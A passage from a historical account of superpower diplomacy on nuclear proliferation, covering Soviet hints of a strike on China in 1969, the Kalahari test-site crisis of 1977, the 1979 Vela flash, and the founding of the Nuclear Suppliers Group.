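| July | The Soviet leadership, to the Italian Communist Party | How would the Italians react to a preventive strike on China's missile and atomic sites? |
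| July | A Soviet specialist on Asia, to a *Newsweek* journalist | How would ordinary Chinese react to a major attack? |
| September | The Soviet military attaché in Tehran, in a conversation that the American embassy reported | Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces |
| 16 September | Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, in the London *Evening News* | Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear sites, and the world would learn of an attack only afterwards |

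Some of these reports are doubtful. Rogers suspected that the Italian account was a garbled version of the Soviet leader's remarks in Moscow in June, which Rogers knew of through a Finnish communist. Soviet officials also occasionally denied the reports. Mikhail Kapitsa of the foreign ministry told a Canadian journalist that a strike was "unthinkable" and that the Western press had invented the idea. Kissinger noticed that such denials kept people talking about a strike.

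### A plan, a test or a threat

Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders considered an attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that after the March ambush the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to get rid of the Chinese threat "once and for all". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a few bombs would hardly annihilate a country of China's size and that the Chinese would fight on. Shevchenko is not an ideal witness, since Burr points out that he sounded much more hawkish when he spoke to an American diplomat in September 1969 than he does in his memoir. In late August American intelligence also noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign that crews are preparing for an attack.

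Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. He thinks it may have given more thought to a conventional air raid, which CIA analysts considered its most attractive military option. But even a successful raid might have led to a long war against a country of 700 million people. Chinese leaders repeatedly threatened to fight such a war, because they did not trust their few missiles to deter anyone. Soviet leaders feared a mass invasion of their thinly defended Far East.

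The hints were probably meant to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Moscow repeatedly offered talks during the same period, and Soviet officials kept the hints deniable. Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, told Nixon that Moscow wanted to "scare China stiff", and the results support his view. On 11 September 1969 the Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport. China then agreed to border talks, which opened on 20 October, and dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

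Moscow may also have been testing the Americans. If it had wanted their formal consent, it would probably have asked through someone more senior than Davydov. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko met Rogers in New York on 22 September, and they discussed the planned arms talks, Berlin, the Middle East and how to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. China does not appear in the American record of the conversation, though the two men had also spoken privately beforehand. An approach by a junior diplomat was a low-risk way to gauge the American reaction, because Moscow could disown it. Testing the Americans was also compatible with threatening Beijing, since a friendly American answer would have made the threat more frightening.

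Washington helped to publicise the threat. On 27 August Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that Moscow had been asking East European governments about an attack on China's nuclear programme. He did not mention that it had also asked the United States. Gerson argues that this disclosure convinced Beijing the danger was real, citing Chinese orders of 27 and 28 August for air defence and mobilisation. But Beijing is at least twelve hours ahead of Washington, so Chinese leaders probably issued the first order before they could have heard about Helms's remarks. Beijing had also already complained in June about press reports of such soundings. The ambush of 13 August may have alarmed Mao more than Helms's disclosure did, since in July he had agreed with a group of marshals that a major war was unlikely.

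China soon became more afraid than Moscow had probably intended. Chinese leaders suspected that the border talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October Mao and most of the leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

### Why Nixon would not help

Nixon had taken a position before Davydov asked his question. Kissinger recalls in his memoirs that at a National Security Council meeting on 14 August, Nixon surprised his cabinet by saying that the Soviet Union was more aggressive than China and that letting China be smashed in a war would be against American interests. Kissinger was proud of the later opening to China, so his memoir is not neutral evidence. But Nixon had already acted on this view earlier that month, when he asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing.

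Some officials in Washington thought a Soviet attack on China might benefit the United States. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote on 28 August that a limited war was "by no means a disaster" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called the paper first-rate. An interagency study also identified possible advantages in a conventional war, which could cut Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam, then at war with the United States. But the study concluded that the risks were too great, because the war might turn nuclear, draw in other countries or leave the Soviet Union dominant in Asia.

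The study compared three policies. Supporting China might improve relations with Beijing, but Moscow would react strongly. Supporting the Soviet Union might make Moscow easier to deal with on other matters, but could also encourage it to attack China. According to the study, neutrality would leave the United States the most room to manoeuvre, and might lead both countries to make concessions to keep the Americans out of their quarrel. Washington could stay neutral either by avoiding new agreements with either country or by seeking better relations with both. Kissinger preferred something close to the second approach, with a slight lean towards China, for example through trade.

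Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, gave the public warning in a speech to political scientists on 5 September. He said that the United States would not exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel but would be "deeply concerned" if it grew into a massive breach of the peace. He did not threaten any action. The speech served mainly to tell Beijing that Washington was not plotting with Moscow, and the State Department's consultants had advised avoiding "any whiff of collusion".

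Kissinger still worried about how Moscow's questions looked. On 29 September he warned Nixon that the Soviets might be trying to convince China and the rest of the world that they were secretly consulting the Americans, who would watch an attack calmly. He asked permission to have American diplomats "deplore" reports of a planned strike, and Nixon agreed. It is unclear whether the instructions ever went out.

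Beijing noticed American restraint. Zhou told the French ambassador that Washington had not tried to worsen the Sino-Soviet dispute. In October Kissinger let China know, through Pakistan, that American destroyers would stop patrolling the Taiwan Strait. China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters.

### The alert of October 1969

On 13 October the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, stopped its training flights and readied as many bombers as possible to take off at short notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the order that began the alert, called for steps that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening. It described the exercise as a test of readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of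 Staff (Wheeler)* (1969) then proposed further steps through 30 October, which would send the Soviets gradually stronger signals.

The White House never told General Earle Wheeler, the most senior US military officer, what the signals were for. On 6 November he complained that he could not judge whether the operation had worked because its objectives were "unknown". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, the State Department's historians could not determine the signals' purpose even with full access to the classified files, but they offer two explanations.

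One possible explanation for the US nuclear alert of October 1969 is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. Historians have found intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike. Kissinger also wrote in his memoirs that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China's nuclear sites, which may be a veiled reference to the alert.

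The other explanation is that Nixon wanted Moscow to think he might use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that it would press Hanoi to negotiate. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball argued this in 2002, as did Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri in 2003. Nixon had privately warned North Vietnam to expect strong measures if the peace talks made no progress by 1 November. In a telephone call in late September, he told Kissinger that he wanted to make "the tough move" before 15 October, the date of a large anti-war protest. Kissinger asked for two more weeks to let Hanoi respond, and was encouraged by a report that Hanoi had told Moscow about the American warnings.

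The alert's timing fits Vietnam better than China. It began two days before the protest and after China had agreed to border talks, when the danger of a Soviet strike was probably falling. An alert to protect China would also have needed some hint that it concerned China, and none has come to light. Nixon could still have had both purposes. On 27 October the CIA reported that it had seen no sign of acute Soviet concern, so the signal seems to have had little effect.

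### The story of the 130 cities

In April 2010 a Chinese history magazine, *Wenshi Cankao*, published a far more dramatic account. In this version, Soviet diplomats asked the United States to stay neutral while Moscow destroyed the Chinese threat. Kissinger then told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, that Nixon had signed a secret order to prepare a nuclear attack on more than 130 Soviet cities and military bases, and the Soviets backed down. Hot Air's *Nixon blocked Soviet nuclear attack on China in 1969* (2010) was one of the Western reports that repeated this account.

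The first part has some basis, since Davydov did ask how Washington would react. But Gerson finds no evidence of the threat in the archives, and the documents from those months make it very unlikely. Nixon's officials were planning for neutrality. Their contingency paper recommended raising the alert level of American forces if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China, a much more limited response than attacking Soviet cities. Kissinger said in November that even open support for China would be "practically to declare war on the USSR". According to a note in the State Department volume, he was apparently still asking Richardson on 23 October for the instructions to deplore reports of a strike, which he is unlikely to have needed if he had already threatened Moscow with nuclear war.

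### The Soviet proposals of 1970

Moscow raised joint action again in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969 to limit the two superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons. In July 1970 in Vienna, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, privately made a proposal to Gerard Smith, his American counterpart and Foster's successor as director of ACDA. Under the proposal, if either government learned that a third nuclear power was preparing a "provocative" attack, the two would act together to prevent it, or jointly punish the country responsible if they were too late.

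The proposal addressed a real danger, that a third country might fire a missile at one superpower in the hope that it would blame the other and start a war. But Semenov wanted a standing commitment to use force together, which was far more than Kennedy had asked for in 1963. The two governments would have had to agree, perhaps within minutes, on who had attacked and what counted as provocation. Either could also have invented a plot to justify an attack it already wanted to make.

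Nixon turned the proposal down. Kissinger later described it as an offer of an alliance against China, and it could also have applied to Britain and France, the only other declared nuclear powers. An agreement of 30 September 1971 kept the part of the proposal that did not require the two sides to act against anyone. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons. They also agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

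### Brezhnev and the agreement of 1973

Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, now had to worry that the United States might side with China. In the spring of 1972 he proposed that the two superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger thought this would weaken NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He also thought that a promise covering only the superpowers would leave Moscow free to use nuclear weapons against China without fear of American ones.

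Kissinger wanted Soviet cooperation on other matters, so he did not reject the proposal outright. Over the following year, he and his staff rewrote it with the help of the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow, turning an unconditional promise into a set of general principles.

Brezhnev was more direct in private. By Kissinger's account, Brezhnev complained at length about the Chinese while the two men were hunting boar at Zavidovo, north of Moscow, in May 1973, and said that something would have to be done about China's growing nuclear arsenal. Kissinger thought Brezhnev was trying to find out whether the United States would accept a Soviet attack, and answered vaguely that disputes should be settled peacefully. No other witness has confirmed exactly what Brezhnev meant, and he may just have been venting. The following month, on a visit to Nixon in California, Brezhnev warned that a military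 arrangement between the United States and China would have very serious consequences.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. Its main provisions gave Brezhnev little of what he had wanted:

- Each government would refrain from threatening or using force against the other, its allies "and against other countries" in circumstances that could endanger international peace.
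- If a risk of nuclear war arose between them, or between either of them and another country, they would begin "urgent consultations" and try to avert it.
- The agreement did not limit the right of self-defence or either government's obligations to its allies.

The agreement did not commit the two governments to act against anyone. Its reference to other countries gave Washington grounds to object if Moscow attacked China. But outsiders could read the duty to consult as permission for the superpowers to manage everyone else's crises.

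The Chinese government took it that way and accused the superpowers of trying to set up a "nuclear hegemony". Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat that if the United States had wanted hegemony with the Soviet Union, it would not have needed this agreement, because it had received many other offers. His reply also reminded Beijing that Washington could have accepted one of them.

### Useful to one rival, dangerous to the other

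Moscow had refused to act against China under Khrushchev, but by 1969 Washington was the one refusing, although both still said they opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. The biggest change was in China's position between them. Khrushchev could not be seen plotting against a fellow communist state, while Nixon had no such tie to China and could use China against the Soviet Union.

Nixon benefited from the Chinese hostility that worried Brezhnev, because it tied down Soviet troops on a long border and gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with the United States. China's missiles could reach Soviet territory but not American cities, so most of the benefit of a joint strike on its nuclear arsenal would have gone to Moscow. Washington would have weakened a counterweight to its main enemy and shared the blame for the attack.

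According to the 1969 interagency study, each of the three powers wanted to avoid "collusion between the other two". This made joint action hard to propose, because a government that asked its rival to help attack a third country gave that rival a secret it could use to win the third country's trust. Soviet leaders took this risk several times, and Kissinger used their approaches to seek China's trust.

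The prospect of an endless war with China, and of a few surviving Chinese bombs, probably did more than American refusal to keep the Soviet Union from attacking. Davydov had asked only how Washington would react, and Moscow could have acted alone if it expected the Americans to stay neutral, as they planned to do. But Washington's refusal left Moscow to carry the risks alone, and the American opening to Beijing increased them. When Kissinger returned to Beijing in November 1973, he offered Zhou a direct link that would give China early warning of a Soviet missile attack.

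## South Africa's Kalahari test site, 1977

In the first week of August 1977, Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had found a nuclear test site in South Africa. He asked the United States and other governments for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Nixon had rebuffed Soviet approaches about China, but Carter's officials checked Brezhnev's claim, decided that it was probably right and put pressure on South Africa. By 23 August, South Africa had promised them that it would not conduct a test.

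South Africa was an easier target than China. It did not yet have a bomb, and neither superpower was bound to defend it. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with its white-minority government, which apartheid had made an outcast in much of the world. Washington wanted South African help in negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia, but it did not need South Africa as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Because Western countries supplied South Africa's civil nuclear industry, Moscow could also use the discovery of the test site to embarrass them.

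### What Washington and Moscow already knew

South Africa began producing uranium for the American and British weapons programmes in 1952, according to a United Nations expert report, *Implementation of the Declaration on the Denuclearization of Africa* (1980). In July 1970 its prime minister, John Vorster, announced that South African scientists had developed a new way to enrich uranium. By 1977 the country had a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, with no international safeguards. Its declared purpose was to make fuel for power reactors, but South Africa could adapt it to make weapons material, as British officials noted in a paper summarised in *Pages 22-23 from FCO 452131* (2023). South Africa had refused to sign the NPT but belonged to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allows underground tests.

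American officials knew about the plant and had some evidence of weapons research, but they did not know about the test site, or at least had not recognised it. The UN experts believed that American satellites had not been watching the area, although some occasionally passed over the Kalahari desert. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, which summarises a newspaper report on British government papers, suggests that Washington had similar pictures but did not tell London until after Brezhnev had. Both accounts could be right if the Americans had photographs but had not studied them closely, as had happened with China's Lop Nur site in 1961.

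Later accounts credit the discovery to Cosmos 922 and Cosmos 932, two Soviet photographic satellites that flew in July. History News Network dates the discovery to about a week before 8 August and reports that the South Africans had drilled two shafts, each 750 feet deep, at Vastrap. BusinessTech, a South African news site, dates the shafts to 1976 and 1977, so the second may have been quite new. NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a summary of a *New York Times* report, says an American intelligence official thought the Soviets had improved their satellite photography with new high-resolution cameras from East Germany.

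Washington knew that South Africa might soon be able to make weapons material, but it did not know where to look for preparations to test a weapon until Moscow told it.

### The private message and the public accusation

Soviet diplomats also approached Britain, France and West Germany. In a letter of 8 August to James Callaghan, the British prime minister, Brezhnev said the matter was of "very great importance" and asked Britain to put pressure on South Africa.

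The next day the party newspaper *Pravda* carried a statement by TASS, the Soviet state news agency. According to TASS, South Africa had nearly completed its work on nuclear weapons, was preparing to test them, and had built up its armed forces with the support of "certain" NATO states and Israel. TASS said the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate with other states to prevent South Africa from producing the weapons. The statement did not mention the Kalahari or say where the test site was.

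Washington's first reaction was sceptical and rather annoyed. On 10 August, acting secretary of state Warren Christopher sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). He agreed that the two powers had a special responsibility for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but wrote that the United States had "no evidence" that South Africa was developing a weapon or preparing to test one. He asked for the site's size and layout, and for its coordinates, which would presumably have helped the Americans aim their satellites.

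In the draft, Christopher also objected that the Soviet Union had raised the matter alongside a press statement, whereas the United States had avoided public comment when raising sensitive proliferation questions with Moscow in the past. He added that American diplomats had already questioned the South African government, which had assured them "in absolute terms" that its nuclear programme was peaceful.

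### The plan of 13 August

American satellites photographed the site within a few days. The pictures showed a hole for an underground test, a tower and other structures usual at such sites. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a memorandum of 13 August, concluded that South Africa had probably built an underground nuclear test site, but could not establish whether a test was imminent. Philip Farley, a State Department official, wanted to act at once. He was worried about a test, and also about losing control of the response. A United Nations conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos, Nigeria, on 22 August, and African states or Moscow might take the matter to the Security Council. He proposed these steps:

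1. On 15 August William Bowdler, the American ambassador, would warn South Africa that a test would have the most serious consequences.
2. The United States would ask France, the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join it in requesting an inspection of the site. Canada, Britain or the IAEA might also take part, to make the findings more credible.
3. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation and consider other measures.
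4. If inspectors found a test site, South Africa would have to dismantle it, promise never to test, put all its nuclear plants under safeguards and start joining the NPT.

Farley left South Africa a way to save face. The United States might accept a refusal of inspection if South Africa dismantled the site, even without admitting what it was for, and met the other conditions. He also wanted to contact Israel to make sure it did not associate itself with South Africa over the site.

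The next day Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the request for a joint inspection to French Foreign Minister Louis de Guiringaud. In the message, the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Vance called the response a test of whether nuclear suppliers could work together. He was not satisfied with South Africa's assurance of "peaceful purposes", because India had used the same words about its 1974 nuclear explosion. He wanted South Africa to say plainly whether it had a test site, whatever it called the explosions.

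Vance also told Guiringaud that Washington was asking Moscow to avoid, for a week, any action that might interfere with efforts to prevent a test. According to NZPA, Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. Five days earlier, the American position had been that there was "no evidence" for it. According to the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a telegram to the embassy in Tokyo, Washington also told Moscow that it fully shared the concern and had already raised the matter with South Africa.

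### From an inspection to three promises

South African officials denied everything. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), an archive's summary of a British paper, mentions a "stormy" meeting between the South Africans and the Americans. Vance explained the American evidence to Roelof Botha, South Africa's foreign minister, in a 1977 letter, which the Wilson Center's archive lists as *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*.

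On 19 August Washington stopped insisting on an inspection. It had a technical team ready to fly to South Africa, but Vance did not want to push its government into an "intransigent position" three days before the Lagos conference. He sent Bowdler new instructions in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977). The United States would accept South Africa's word for now, and wanted three assurances that it could make public: that South Africa did not have nuclear explosives or intend to develop them, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that nobody would test any in South Africa.

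American officials also prepared a threat. The U.S. State Department's *Contingency Statement on South African Nuclear Program for Lagos Conference* (1977) contains a speech for Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations. Young was to say that the United States would suspend all nuclear cooperation and seek an urgent Security Council meeting if South Africa did not give adequate assurances soon. The officials wanted Bowdler to tell the South Africans that Young would give the speech unless they answered by Monday, 22 August. Just after the officials drafted this ultimatum, Bowdler telephoned to report that Brand Fourie, the head of South Africa's foreign ministry, saw "no problem" with the three points. The ultimatum therefore cannot have produced the concession, although earlier warnings may have.

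Britain, France and West Germany took part in the diplomacy. The British were reluctant to tell South Africa that they had evidence of a weapons programme, because the evidence was American. In another telegram, *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (U.S. State Department, 20 August 1977), Vance pointed out that the French had simply cited evidence supplied by the United States, and said that the British could do the same. He did not want the United States to relay messages between Britain and France.

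On 22 August Guiringaud said publicly that a test could have serious consequences for France's relations with South Africa. He also said that South African authorities had described the planned explosion as peaceful. If he was right, they had admitted to France that they were preparing a nuclear explosion, while Botha was calling such reports "wholly and totally unfounded". American newspapers reported that Western governments had privately threatened to break off diplomatic relations. The American plans of 13 and 20 August included only ending nuclear cooperation, going to the Security Council and taking other, unspecified steps.

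Carter announced the three assurances at a press conference on 23 August. The South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home that he had also called for international safeguards on South Africa's nuclear programme. Vorster gave a speech in Cape Town the next day, and the foreign ministry repeated the denials in a cable to its posts abroad, including that embassy.

| Subject | American plan, 13 August | American request, 19 August | South Africa's response |
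|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | Immediate access | Useful, but no longer required | Did not allow it |
| The site itself | Dismantle it if it is for nuclear tests | Promise that it is not | Promised |
| Nuclear explosives | Promise never to test | Promise not to develop them, or to test them in South Africa | Promised |
| Safeguards | On all nuclear plants at once | Recommended | Did not accept until 1991 |
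| The NPT | Start the process of joining | Recommended | Offered talks, joined in 1991 |

On 22 August, State Department officials Harrop and Kreisberg (1977) sent Christopher a memorandum for Carter, *South African Nuclear Issue*. They warned that if American diplomacy stopped at private assurances, the United States would become the sole guarantor of a country that could still explode a device at very short notice. Joining the NPT would not open the Kalahari site to inspectors, because South Africa had not declared any nuclear material there. The usual 18-month delay in applying safeguards would also give South Africa time to make weapons-grade uranium. Other countries might conclude that they could build a test site as long as they stopped short of an explosion.

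In October Vorster told an American television network that he was not aware of any promise to Carter. The State Department replied that Vorster had repeated all three assurances in a letter to Carter on 13 October.

A year later, American experts could still explain some features of the site only as preparations for a nuclear test. A South African general had offered to explain them by marking up American photographs, but Fourie resisted further talks. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in South Africa to the Department of State* records a conversation in which he said that the site was exclusively a defence matter and that he had thought Carter accepted Vorster's assurances. South Africa was now using those assurances as a reason not to answer questions.

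### How far the superpowers cooperated

White House officials told the *New York Times* at the end of August that cooperation over South Africa had helped to ease relations with Moscow, strained by Carter's criticism of its treatment of dissidents. They were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately and in a reasonable tone instead of publicly denouncing South Africa and blaming its Western suppliers, although TASS had done almost exactly that. The officials wanted to show that relations were improving, and they did not mention the complaint about Soviet publicity in Christopher's draft.

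The Soviet timing also suggests a second purpose. British officials noticed that the allegations came just before the Lagos conference, where they were likely to have an impact. Brezhnev sent the conference a message, which the Soviet government then circulated at the United Nations (1977). If Moscow had wanted only to stop the test, it could have given Washington time to check the information before publishing the charge. But a private warning might have led the Americans to keep the matter quiet, and publicity made that harder.

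The two governments cooperated mainly by sharing intelligence. Brezhnev told Carter about the site, Carter confirmed the finding, and they exchanged several more messages before the exchanges stopped. They did not approach South Africa together. A White House official explained that Moscow took no part in the diplomacy because it had no relations with South Africa. That was true, but Washington could have consulted Moscow more about what to demand. On 22 August Harrop and Kreisberg listed the Soviet Union among the governments to consult, but warned that it might disrupt the settlement because it had a special interest in the region and could watch the site itself.

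Soviet publicity helped produce the result by making the Americans act faster, but it probably also made them settle for less. Farley's sense of urgency owed much to the Lagos conference and the threat of action in the Security Council, where the TASS charges would have helped South Africa's critics. The same deadline was one of Vance's reasons for giving up on an inspection.

The Soviet Union had found the site, which the United States and its allies had missed, but it lacked the trade and diplomatic ties that gave them influence over South Africa. Moscow also gave up little in the arrangement, since Western governments confronted South Africa and bore any damage to their relations with it. White House officials saw the episode as part of nearly three years of close cooperation against proliferation, which included the nuclear suppliers' meetings in London.

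### A test without enriched uranium

The day before Carter's press conference, his national security adviser sent him *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977), which summarised an assessment by officials from several intelligence agencies. They expected South Africa to continue its weapons programme and eventually test a bomb. They thought Vorster might briefly delay a test if he saw a chance of much better relations with Washington, or if a test might upset negotiations such as those on Namibia. But they could foresee no credible Western threat that would stop South Africa from testing once it had decided to.

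The forecast depended on the assumption that South Africa could carry out a test within weeks and without foreign help. After President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, people who had worked on it said that South Africa could not have done so, and that in August 1977 they had been preparing a "cold" test, which would not have produced a nuclear explosion. They would have lowered a device, complete except for its enriched uranium core, into one of the shafts to rehearse the procedure and check the instruments. The Valindaba plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and they expected to be ready for a real test about a year later.

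The UN experts estimated in 1980 that South Africa could have had enough material for a bomb by August 1977, but they did not know how well the enrichment plant worked because South Africa kept those details secret. Participants in the programme knew how well it worked, although they had some interest in making the programme seem less threatening. IAEA inspectors later checked the plant's operating records and found them consistent with the amount of enriched uranium that South Africa declared. The participants' later account also agrees with a State Department message to the embassy in Tokyo on 22 August, which said that American information did not suggest an imminent test.

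This makes South Africa's compliance less surprising, because Vorster gave up a rehearsal and did not have to cancel a fully prepared explosion. The agencies' pessimistic forecast of what would happen once South Africa had decided to test was never properly checked against events.

The pressure still led South African technicians to abandon the Kalahari site, so they lost both the rehearsal and the full test that was to follow. They could probably have found another way to test, but satellites might also have photographed any new site. The loss mattered less to them than it would have to the Chinese in 1964, because South Africa was building a gun-type bomb, which did not need a test.

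The United States still knew little about the programme. Eight months after the discovery, *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* showed that American agencies were still unsure what South Africa was doing, despite much effort to collect technical information. According to History News Network, papers released later show that American intelligence never penetrated the secrecy around South Africa's nuclear activities.

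### The arms embargo

On 4 November 1977 the UN Security Council, including both superpowers, voted unanimously to impose an arms embargo on South Africa. Resolution 418 required all states to stop supplying the country with weapons and to refrain from any cooperation with it in making nuclear ones. The UN experts called the embargo one of the consequences of the Kalahari crisis, but events inside South Africa were probably more important. The black activist Steve Biko had died in police custody in September, and in October the government banned many of the organisations and newspapers that opposed it.

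The resolution did not restrict civil nuclear trade. From late 1977 the United States offered to keep supplying fuel for South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor and for the Koeberg power station, then under construction near Cape Town, if South Africa joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its plants. South African officials objected that the treaty was an affront to their sovereignty and that safeguards on the enrichment plant might reveal commercial secrets. American officials hoped the offer of fuel would persuade them, but many other governments thought any nuclear cooperation with South Africa endangered peace.

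### The flash of September 1979

South Africa came under suspicion again two years later, when an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, recorded a double flash of light in the early hours of 22 September 1979. An atmospheric nuclear explosion produces a brief, intense flash that fades as the shock wave hides the fireball, then a longer one as the fireball becomes visible again. Very few natural events look the same. The satellite's field of view was about 3,000 miles across and included southern Africa and parts of the Indian Ocean, the South Atlantic and Antarctica. Many American officials and scientists at first assumed that South Africa had exploded a bomb of two to four kilotons, much less powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

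American experts disagreed about the flash. *Pages 124-126 from FCO 105259* (2023) contains a British note of a meeting with John Marcum, a White House official. According to the note, one panel found the satellite had not malfunctioned, and the Nuclear Intelligence Panel thought the flash was probably a nuclear explosion. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Aresnal* reproduces an account of a CIA-sponsored panel that reported in October 1979.

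Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then convened a panel of scientists from outside the government, who concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It differed from the signals of earlier explosions in a way that suggested a source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlit debris thrown off when a small meteoroid hit it. The panel also found no convincing evidence from other sources. Searches for radioactive debris found nothing reliable, and sound and earthquake sensors picked up only weak signals or none. A radar in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance travelling through the upper atmosphere that morning, but a tropical storm might have caused it.

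The UN experts were not satisfied with this explanation, pointing out that a very small bomb exploded at low altitude might leave no detectable fallout and that a country might have taken great care to hide a test. The American government had not released full details of the signal. South Africa had almost certainly carried out a test, according to CIA documents released years later and reported in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990). Others have suspected Israel, possibly with South African help. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb in the ocean off southern Africa.

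South Africa's part in any test remains unproven. People in the programme later said the country did not complete its first usable bomb until November 1979, two months after the flash. If the flash was a South African or joint test at sea, it broke the first promise of 1977, not to develop nuclear explosives, but not the third, which covered only tests "in South Africa". The UN experts had noticed this loophole.

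The UN record contains little sign of the Soviet help that Washington had received in 1977. The UN Secretary-General and the UN's committee against apartheid asked member states for information about the flash. The Soviet Union was not among the nine governments that replied.

### Six bombs and the end of the programme

South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret and had begun a seventh. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, its leaders planned to tell Western governments privately about the bombs, and then perhaps test one to force the West to help. They did not plan to use the bombs on a battlefield. They had not entirely given up on the Kalahari site, and in 1987 officials had a steel building put up over one of the shafts so that technicians could check the shaft's condition.

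De Klerk ended the programme after he became president in September 1989. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, and South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. IAEA inspectors then began checking its nuclear material, although de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs for almost two more years.

International pressure probably contributed to this decision, because South Africa could not escape its isolation while it stayed outside the treaty. The bombs had also lost most of their purpose. In December 1988, American diplomats, with Soviet encouragement, brokered an agreement that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid, and some historians think he did not want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons.

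## Export rules, regular consultations and protected allies, 1974–1991

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described the test as peaceful. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not break the treaty. It had obtained much of what it needed for the device through ordinary trade. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s without international safeguards. The United States had supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium, and an American firm had helped design the plant that extracted the plutonium. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

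The United States and the Soviet Union responded by helping set up a group of nuclear exporters with common rules. They also consulted each other regularly about proliferation, even when relations were otherwise bad. But both made exceptions for countries they needed.

### Seven exporters in London

The NPT required safeguards on exports of nuclear equipment but did not discourage its members from selling plants that produce bomb material. A committee of treaty members led by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had drawn up a list of exports that required safeguards. The list did not cover enrichment or reprocessing technology, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty or the committee.

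In August 1974 Kissinger decided to bring the main nuclear exporters together, approaching Moscow and Paris first. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when other countries had more to fear from proliferation, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). His advisers worried that the Soviet Union would dislike being the only communist state among American allies, so they suggested telling Moscow that its own allies could join later. By December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend.

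France took longer to agree because its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and West Germany would not take part without it. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, writes that pressure from Washington and Moscow brought both countries in. The American documents suggest that concessions mattered at least as much for France. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven governments, including Japan's, first met in London in April 1975. Their group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had 15 members by 1977.

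### How the trigger list works

The suppliers agreed on guidelines in November 1975, with a "trigger list" attached. It covers fissile material, reactors, heavy water, and enrichment and reprocessing equipment, along with some of the know-how for running such plants. A sale of anything on the list to a non-nuclear state triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The guidelines set other conditions too:

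- The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, including a "peaceful" one like India's.
- It must protect the material and plants against theft and sabotage, and obtain similar assurances before passing them on.
- It may not use an imported enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.
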